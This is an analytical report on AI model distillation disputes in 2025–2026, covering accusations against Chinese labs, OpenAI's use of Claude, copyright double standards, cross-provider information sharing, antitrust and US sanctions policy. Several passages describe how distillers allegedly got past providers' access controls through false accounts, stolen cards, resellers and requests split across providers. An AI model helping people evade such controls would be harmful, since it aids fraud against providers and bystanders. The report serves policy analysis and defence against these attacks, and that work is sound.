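Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had also been using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched, in breach of Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard in the industry, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

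Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not say how xAI got access or how much data it collected, so xAI's distillation can't be compared with the campaigns Anthropic has described.

Researchers have been much more open. Stanford disclosed in its documentation for Alpaca, a small model from 2023, that the training data came from an OpenAI model, and it ruled out commercial use partly because of OpenAI's terms. The s1 team, which taught its model competition maths with 1,000 examples, published the reasoning traces it had collected from Gemini. It is debatable whether either model "competes" with its teacher.

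### American products built on Chinese models

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers are also now building products on Chinese open models. One likely example is Cursor, an American coding tool. Programmers on Hacker News, a discussion site, described its coding model as a fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, though their comments are weak evidence by themselves. Such a product would be legitimate under the licence they quoted, which only requires products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5".

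Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, reportedly used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. This is a closer parallel to what the Chinese labs allegedly did. Tom's Hardware took the claim from the South China Morning Post. If Thinking Machines ran the public weights, it needed no account with Moonshot and had no access rules to get around.

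China's Commerce Ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. But most of the known examples involve models that their developers chose to publish, so they don't show that American companies distil Chinese models secretly.

### Is there a double standard?

The developers accusing rivals of copying trained their own models on other people's work, mostly without asking. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covered roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). As of February 2026, music publishers were also suing Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, and OpenAI faced 12 consolidated copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of others' work differed from what DeepSeek and the other labs had done, but none had replied by the time it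 published.

One possible answer comes from Anthropic, which told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training on copyrighted works is fair use partly because it doesn't prevent the sale of the originals. A model distilled from Claude does the same job as Claude, often for less money, so it can take Claude's customers. By this test, copying Claude is worse than training on a novel. But writers object that chatbots now produce text that competes with theirs. They have a point about stock articles and simple illustrations, so the test doesn't separate the two cases as clearly as Anthropic needs.

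The accusers have a somewhat better argument on consent. An API customer agrees not to train a competitor, whereas most authors never had an agreement with Anthropic. But that also means Anthropic never offered them a choice. In another case, Anthropic argued that it couldn't have licensed enough material "at any price". A developer trying to catch up with too little data might say the same about Claude's reasoning.

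The usual reply is that the Chinese labs did more than train on a competitor's answers. They allegedly used false identities and stolen cards, and evaded regional bans. The known cases vary a lot in this respect:

| Case | How the developer got access | Did the rules allow the use? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's alleged account pools | False accounts, from an unsupported country | No |
| SenseTime's alleged purchase of transcripts | Through vendors | Probably not for the vendors; unclear for the buyer |
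| OpenAI's use of Claude in 2025 | Openly | Disputed |
| s1's use of Gemini's reasoning | Openly, with the data published | Depends on whether s1 competes with Gemini |
| Windsurf's use of Claude | Openly, as a paying customer | Apparently yes |
| Inkling's reported use of Kimi K2.5 | Probably from public weights | Apparently yes |

The reply works well for the first row, because stolen cards and credentials have victims outside the AI industry, and nothing Anthropic did to authors excuses charging a stranger's card. The authors' lawsuit also supports drawing the line there. The judge held that training on books could be fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, so Anthropic paid for how it had obtained the books. If how training material was obtained matters for Claude, it matters for Qwen too.

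Evading a regional ban is harder to judge. Even a student in China who wants Claude's help with homework has to hide their location, so concealment alone is weak evidence of copying. It becomes serious when a lab that knows it is barred hides behind thousands of accounts.

A lab might sign up under its own name from a country the provider serves, pay full price, and train a rival model on the answers. This still breaks its contract, and it is dishonest if the lab planned to do so when it accepted the terms. But it is a familiar kind of commercial dispute, not an "attack" or "theft". Accusations of copying get most of their moral force from fraud, such as using stolen cards or evading regional restrictions, so providers can't condemn everyone who trains on their models' answers with the same force.

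### Do the bans protect safety or market share?

Anthropic says it bans customers from training competing models on Claude's answers because those models lack Claude's safety measures, and because customers shouldn't use Anthropic's investment to build a direct competitor. A Hacker News commenter mocked the safety argument, since the rule permits models without Anthropic's safeguards as long as they don't compete. That is a bit unfair, because a summarising tool is less dangerous than a general model. But a competitor with better safeguards than Anthropic's would still need permission, so the rule as written mainly protects Anthropic's business.

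Protecting the business is a fair reason to ban customers from training competing models on a developer's outputs, since easy copying discourages a leader from investing in research. But the biggest American suppliers all have similar bans, so a new company that wants to build a general assistant can't train on answers from GPT, Claude or Gemini without permission. It also has to compete with firms that trained on the open web when fewer publishers objected. It can pay human experts to produce training data, which is far more expensive, or use an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the bans push American start-ups towards the developers that Washington wants to hold back.

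Moonshot and Zhipu are poorly placed to complain about this. Moonshot forbids its own users to register accounts in bulk, lend them to others or automate their requests, all of which Anthropic and the US agencies describe in the campaigns against Claude. DeepSeek is more consistent, at least about training, because it lets others train on its models' outputs, as it allegedly did with other developers' models.

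### The case against the accusers

Chinese critics say the accusations are meant to hold China back. Tian Feng, the former SenseTime institute head, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", an old complaint about rich countries that forbid others the methods they used to grow rich. Here, the ladder is free use of other people's data. Tian also said Anthropic wanted to distract people from its own record. The article accuses Anthropic of using litigation to protect a monopoly, but the document it describes is a letter, and Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the first three labs when Lichtenberg wrote in February.

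The accusers stand to gain from their accusations. Anthropic used its February accusation to press for tighter export controls on chips, which would hurt the companies it named. Chen and Zhang cite a Bloomberg report that American companies fear cheap imitations will take their customers. The accusations also help with investors, who might wonder why American labs need to spend so much more if Chinese labs had nearly caught up through good engineering alone.

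But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued for export controls in January 2025, a year before the company's first report accusing rivals. He may sincerely believe that the controls make the world safer, though people tend to notice evidence for what they already believe. Some of what Anthropic has published is also embarrassing to the company, including its admission that one rival got more than 150 million exchanges past its defences.

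A motive to accuse makes an accusation weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a lab did or didn't run a large campaign. If the provider would accuse a guilty lab with probability *a* and an innocent one with probability *b*, then after an accusation the chance of guilt is

a ÷ (a + b)

Suppose a provider accuses 80% of guilty labs and 20% of innocent ones. If a lab had a 50% chance of being guilty before the accusation, it has an 80% chance afterwards. If commercial interest leads the provider to accuse 60% of innocent labs, the chance rises to only 57%. The accusation is almost useless as evidence when the two rates are close, but it is evidence of innocence only if the provider is more likely to accuse innocent labs than guilty ones.

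The providers' self-interest is a good reason to doubt the parts of the account they can shape, such as how many exchanges they attribute to each lab (which is hard to check from outside), their use of the word "attack", and how much of China's progress they say came from copying. It doesn't weaken evidence they didn't produce, such as the Chinese papers and patents that Reuters reviewed.

The charge of hypocrisy concerns whether Anthropic is entitled to complain. It has little bearing on whether the accusations are true, since a company that pirated books can still be right about who copied its model. The argument that everyone distils makes the accusations more plausible, because the Chinese labs are unlikely to be the only exception.

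## What can governments and joint action add?

US officials have threatened to punish Chinese labs for covert distillation, but no sanctions or prosecutions for it were publicly known by early December 2026. American developers share some warning signs with each other, though less than they could, partly because their lawyers worry about competition law. China defends distillation as normal practice and has threatened to retaliate if the US uses the issue to hold back Chinese companies.

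### Why competitors share warning signs

According to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, distillers deliberately split their requests among several providers, so each sees only a fragment. A reseller that loses access to one provider can keep using the others.

Suppose a reseller's network uses Claude, GPT and Gemini, and each provider has a 50% chance of spotting it in a given month. If they act separately, the chance that at least one of them misses it is

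1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

so the reseller nearly always has something left to sell. If the first provider to spot the network tells the others, it survives only when all three miss it, which happens 12.5% of the time. The real benefit is smaller, because providers look for similar signs and tend to miss the same networks.

When providers share flags on suspicious customers, they also spread their mistakes. If three providers each wrongly flag a different 0.1% of honest customers and all act on each other's flags, about 0.3% of honest customers lose all three suppliers at once. At present, a customer banned by mistake can move to a competitor. A flag from another company therefore justifies examining an account, but is a poor reason to ban it.

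Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum, which also includes Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes several sharing efforts there but suggests that they have not gone far on distillation. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This cooperation falls well short of the major labs' pledge earlier this year to work together, which Tom's Hardware mentions. Companies do share some information, since Anthropic said in February that other companies' observations had helped it identify labs.

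The Center for a New American Security has suggested sharing account details, the networks that requests come from, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two providers can compare codes to tell whether they received the same text, without showing it to each other. But changing a single character changes the code, so matching hashes would reveal a fixed instruction like the one Alibaba allegedly added to every request, but not questions that a distiller keeps rewording.

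The forum also lacks start-ups and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, although the US agencies list SpaceXAI's Grok models among those that Chinese labs distilled.

### The antitrust worry

Agreements between rivals on whom to serve or what to sell raise concerns under competition law. US courts judge many such agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but they treat some, including certain agreements to limit output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. An AI developer can probably tell a competitor about a stolen payment card lawfully, but an agreement to hold back new models is much riskier.

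If developers agreed to hold back models, this could slow copying more than sharing account details does, because distillers couldn't switch to a rival's similar model. But honest customers would also have to wait and might pay more for the models still on sale, which are harms that competition law is meant to prevent.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. Companies have little official guidance to reassure them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. The agencies have asked for comments on a replacement but had issued nothing on AI security as of a summer 2026 article in Just Security.

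Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress wrote that protection into law. According to Just Security, the law doesn't cover the newer AI risks. Congress extended it in February, but only to the end of September 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

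It is hard to tell how much of the companies' caution comes from the law. Just Security's writers helped develop a bill that would fix the legal problem, so they have a reason to stress it, and they admit that commercial and personal rivalries may play a part. A provider that shares its evidence also tells competitors about its customers and weaknesses. But each provider gains when the others defend themselves.

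Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July. A summary from Schiff's office (2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters. Ten days earlier, Schiff and Banks had proposed similar language as an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. The amendment, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would let companies exchange information about certain AI security risks. They could also coordinate delays to new models if they told the attorney general first. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security.

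The amendment may fit the campaigns badly. It covers unauthorised access on behalf of China or of an entity that China owns, controls or directs. Moonshot and DeepSeek are private companies, and US agencies have said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. American companies could instead argue that the copied skills create a serious risk, for example by helping people build cyber weapons. That argument would fit Zhipu's alleged collection of hacking skills, but not a campaign to copy customer-service conversations. The amendment also says that the protection for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts. If three providers jointly agreed to refuse a reseller, the reseller might call that a boycott.

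### The legal remedies

A provider can sue, prosecutors can bring charges, and the government can restrict trade. Each approach has a serious weakness.

| Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The reseller may have signed the contract, not the lab |
| Computer fraud | Breaking a website's terms is generally not enough |
| Trade secrets | Ordinary answers aren't secret, and the case for hidden reasoning is untested |
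| Copyright in the answers | An AI system can't be an author |
| Export controls | The lab may get what it needs through subsidiaries or intermediaries |
| Sanctions | China may retaliate, and American users of Chinese models may suffer |

**Lawsuits and prosecutions.** A contract is most useful against a company that signed up in its own name and has assets a US court can reach. If a lab used resellers or false accounts, the provider would first have to prove who was behind the traffic, and would probably have to reveal some of its detection methods to do so.

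Computer-fraud law fits the use of false credentials better, but Just Security's earlier article supporting sanctions warns that charges against people in China would be hard to enforce under any law. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) also questions whether existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are strong enough to deal with industrial-scale, state-affiliated copying.

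Charges over stolen payment cards would avoid many of the arguments about who owns Claude's answers. They would be most useful against account merchants outside China. To convict someone at a lab, prosecutors would have to show that the person knew about the stolen cards, which is hard when the lab goes through a reseller.

**Export controls.** The Commerce Department's Entity List is easier to use because it doesn't require a trial. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and officials usually refuse. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens US security or foreign policy interests.

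But Zhipu's case shows that a listing may achieve little. The department listed it in January 2025 for helping China's military to modernise. Since then, Zhipu has allegedly copied Claude and has released some of the strongest open-weight models. Listed companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed to continue restricted work. A rule extending the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies would help, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

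**Sanctions.** Just Security's earlier article proposes going further in stages. After listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the president would bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for AI training, and would sanction the individuals and resellers involved. If the labs still carried on, he would then freeze their assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. At each stage, the government would say what a lab had to do to get the penalties lifted.

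That last condition is sensible, because a lab that expects permanent punishment has no reason to stop. But it also requires a way to show that a lab has stopped distilling, and a lab that has stopped might look much like one using a reseller that hides its traffic better.

Full sanctions would also affect American companies that offer or build on Chinese open-weight models. They might have to replace those models or get permission to keep paying for them, depending on how the government wrote the order.

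### What Washington has done

The US government's main actions on distillation up to early December were:

| Date in 2026 | Action | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| April | White House memo accuses foreign entities of industrial-scale distillation | No penalties announced |
| 22 April | House committee approves the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Not law |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the antitrust bill | Not law |
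| 23 July | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warns of sanctions and Entity List designations | None known |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI publish their advisory | Recommendations only |
| 22 October | Two House members introduce the AI Cyber Defense Act | Sent to committee |

According to ASIS International, the White House promised in the April memo to share what it knew with American companies, help them coordinate, and work with them on best practices. It also said it would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The September advisory repeats the call for companies to share information and extends it to allied countries.

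The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the main bill against distillers, would require the State Department to publish a list of foreign attackers and a government committee to vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List. It would also let the president freeze their American assets. Officials could use the volume and coordination of a customer's requests, or how closely their timing matched the development of another model, to infer that the customer was copying.

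As introduced, the bill defines an attack very broadly. A British start-up that paid for Claude in its own name and trained a model on the answers, against Anthropic's terms, could be put on the same list as a lab that used false accounts. The bill covers only foreign companies, so an American company that did the same could not be listed. Because providers write their own terms, they would help decide which foreign companies the US government could punish. The Center for Data Innovation supports action against large-scale copying but wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

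The bill is more carefully written on resellers. It covers foreign businesses that knowingly sell access to people excluded by a provider's location rules, but exempts services that only disguise a user's location to help people in places like China reach the open internet.

The bill might change little even if it passed. The required votes on Entity List designations would apply only to attacks after the government completed its first assessment, so the campaigns Anthropic has reported so far wouldn't trigger them. The president could impose sanctions for those campaigns but wouldn't have to. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the work would need only five more full-time staff and that the bill would affect very few additional people and companies.

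Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always approves. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed this in June in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), and FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, campaigned for it. Neither this bill nor the antitrust bill seems likely to pass that way this year. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the final package. She doesn't mention a distillation bill, though Congress had not yet released the final text.

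The more limited AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST, the government's standards institute, work with companies to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. A common definition could still be useful, since companies now count and describe campaigns differently.

### Why no penalties have followed

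Bessent wrote on 23 July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October. No later listing is publicly known.

The US government could have added DeepSeek to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, without settling any argument about distillation. A committee of several agencies approved the listing in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, two people told Reuters (The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026)). By June 2026, the Commerce Department had added no one to the list since October, its longest pause in more than a decade. The main obstacle therefore seems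 to be trade policy rather than a lack of legal powers, and a new law that leaves penalties to the president's discretion wouldn't remove it.

The administration has acted against Chinese companies in other areas. Its October sanctions on entities connected with Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, followed his conviction by a jury, whereas no court has examined the evidence on distillation. The November rule on rented overseas computing doesn't require proof of copying. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that such limits would have a major effect on the large training runs behind flagship models.

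### China's position

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters, in an account carried by The Straits Times, that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. The Chinese side said it was open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

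China gave up very little by saying this. American lawyers disagree about whether intellectual-property law covers a model's answers, so China could accept the principle and still find that no Chinese company had broken it. The United States might get further by asking about stolen payment cards and false identities, which are easier to call wrong because no one has to decide first who owns a model's answers.

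Beijing also promotes distillation at home. In January, eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses. Chinese government documents don't tell companies to distil American models, though. One person told Reuters that in recent months some developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data. The ministry did not respond to Reuters.

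In September China threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. China has few ways to retaliate against American AI labs directly, since they sell little there. It is more likely to restrict mineral exports, because American manufacturers need heavy rare earths and the United States lacks significant capacity to separate them. Just Security's earlier article names mineral export controls as the more serious risk.

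### Did the APEC meeting change anything?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced no agreement on distillation when they met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. China's account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

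The two leaders had done more about AI at their September meeting in Washington, where they agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Both governments therefore have a reason to avoid a fight over distillation for now. If the truce lapses, the US government will have less to lose by listing DeepSeek.

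### Could monitoring lead to common rules?

Rules on resellers look like the best place to start, because the US and Chinese governments both already dislike the trade. The United States wants to protect its models, and China's security ministry has warned that resellers' services leak Chinese data. Beijing could also act against resellers without accepting any of the accusations against its labs. A US House committee found vendors openly selling accounts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions. Chinese authorities could press payment apps to stop serving these vendors.

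China benefits, though, from the ordinary work its programmers and researchers do through these services, so it might want lawful access to American models in return. A legal service with identity checks would give honest users less reason to buy from resellers, which would leave labs less ordinary traffic to hide their copying in. But it would also give Chinese companies more help from American AI. Many people in Washington oppose giving them that help, and Anthropic currently refuses to sell it.

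A channel for checking disputed accusations would be harder to set up but could be very useful. Anthropic could give Chinese regulators the times and contents of a few requests that it says Moonshot forwarded, and the regulators could compare these with Moonshot's records. Anthropic wouldn't have to explain how it found the rest. China's internet regulator has already questioned staff at Moonshot and DeepSeek about leaked data, so it can probably get the records. The American side would still have to trust the regulator to report honestly and not to help the labs avoid detection in future. Some of the requests contain customers' private information, which the companies would need to remove first.

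Such a channel would need to take complaints from both sides. China's Commerce Ministry says that American companies distil Chinese models too, so Beijing could ask for the same checks on those companies. It may want these checks more if Chinese developers keep more of their best models private, because the developers would then have more to lose from covert copying.

So far, cooperation among American companies has mostly hardened the division between the United States and China. The antitrust bill names China as an adversary, and the AI Cyber Defense Act's definition of eligible companies excludes those headquartered there. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a Chinese security-policy centre, wrote in an article quoted by ASIS International that beliefs about China's rise increasingly shape US policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Sharing evidence only among Americans won't persuade people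 like her that the accusations are true.

Penalties could also interrupt cooperation on safety. Just Security's earlier article supports sanctions but recommends an exception for talks about AI safety and risk if the US government puts Chinese labs on the Entity List. Without that exception, American researchers might need a licence to show a Chinese lab how to fix a dangerous flaw in its model.
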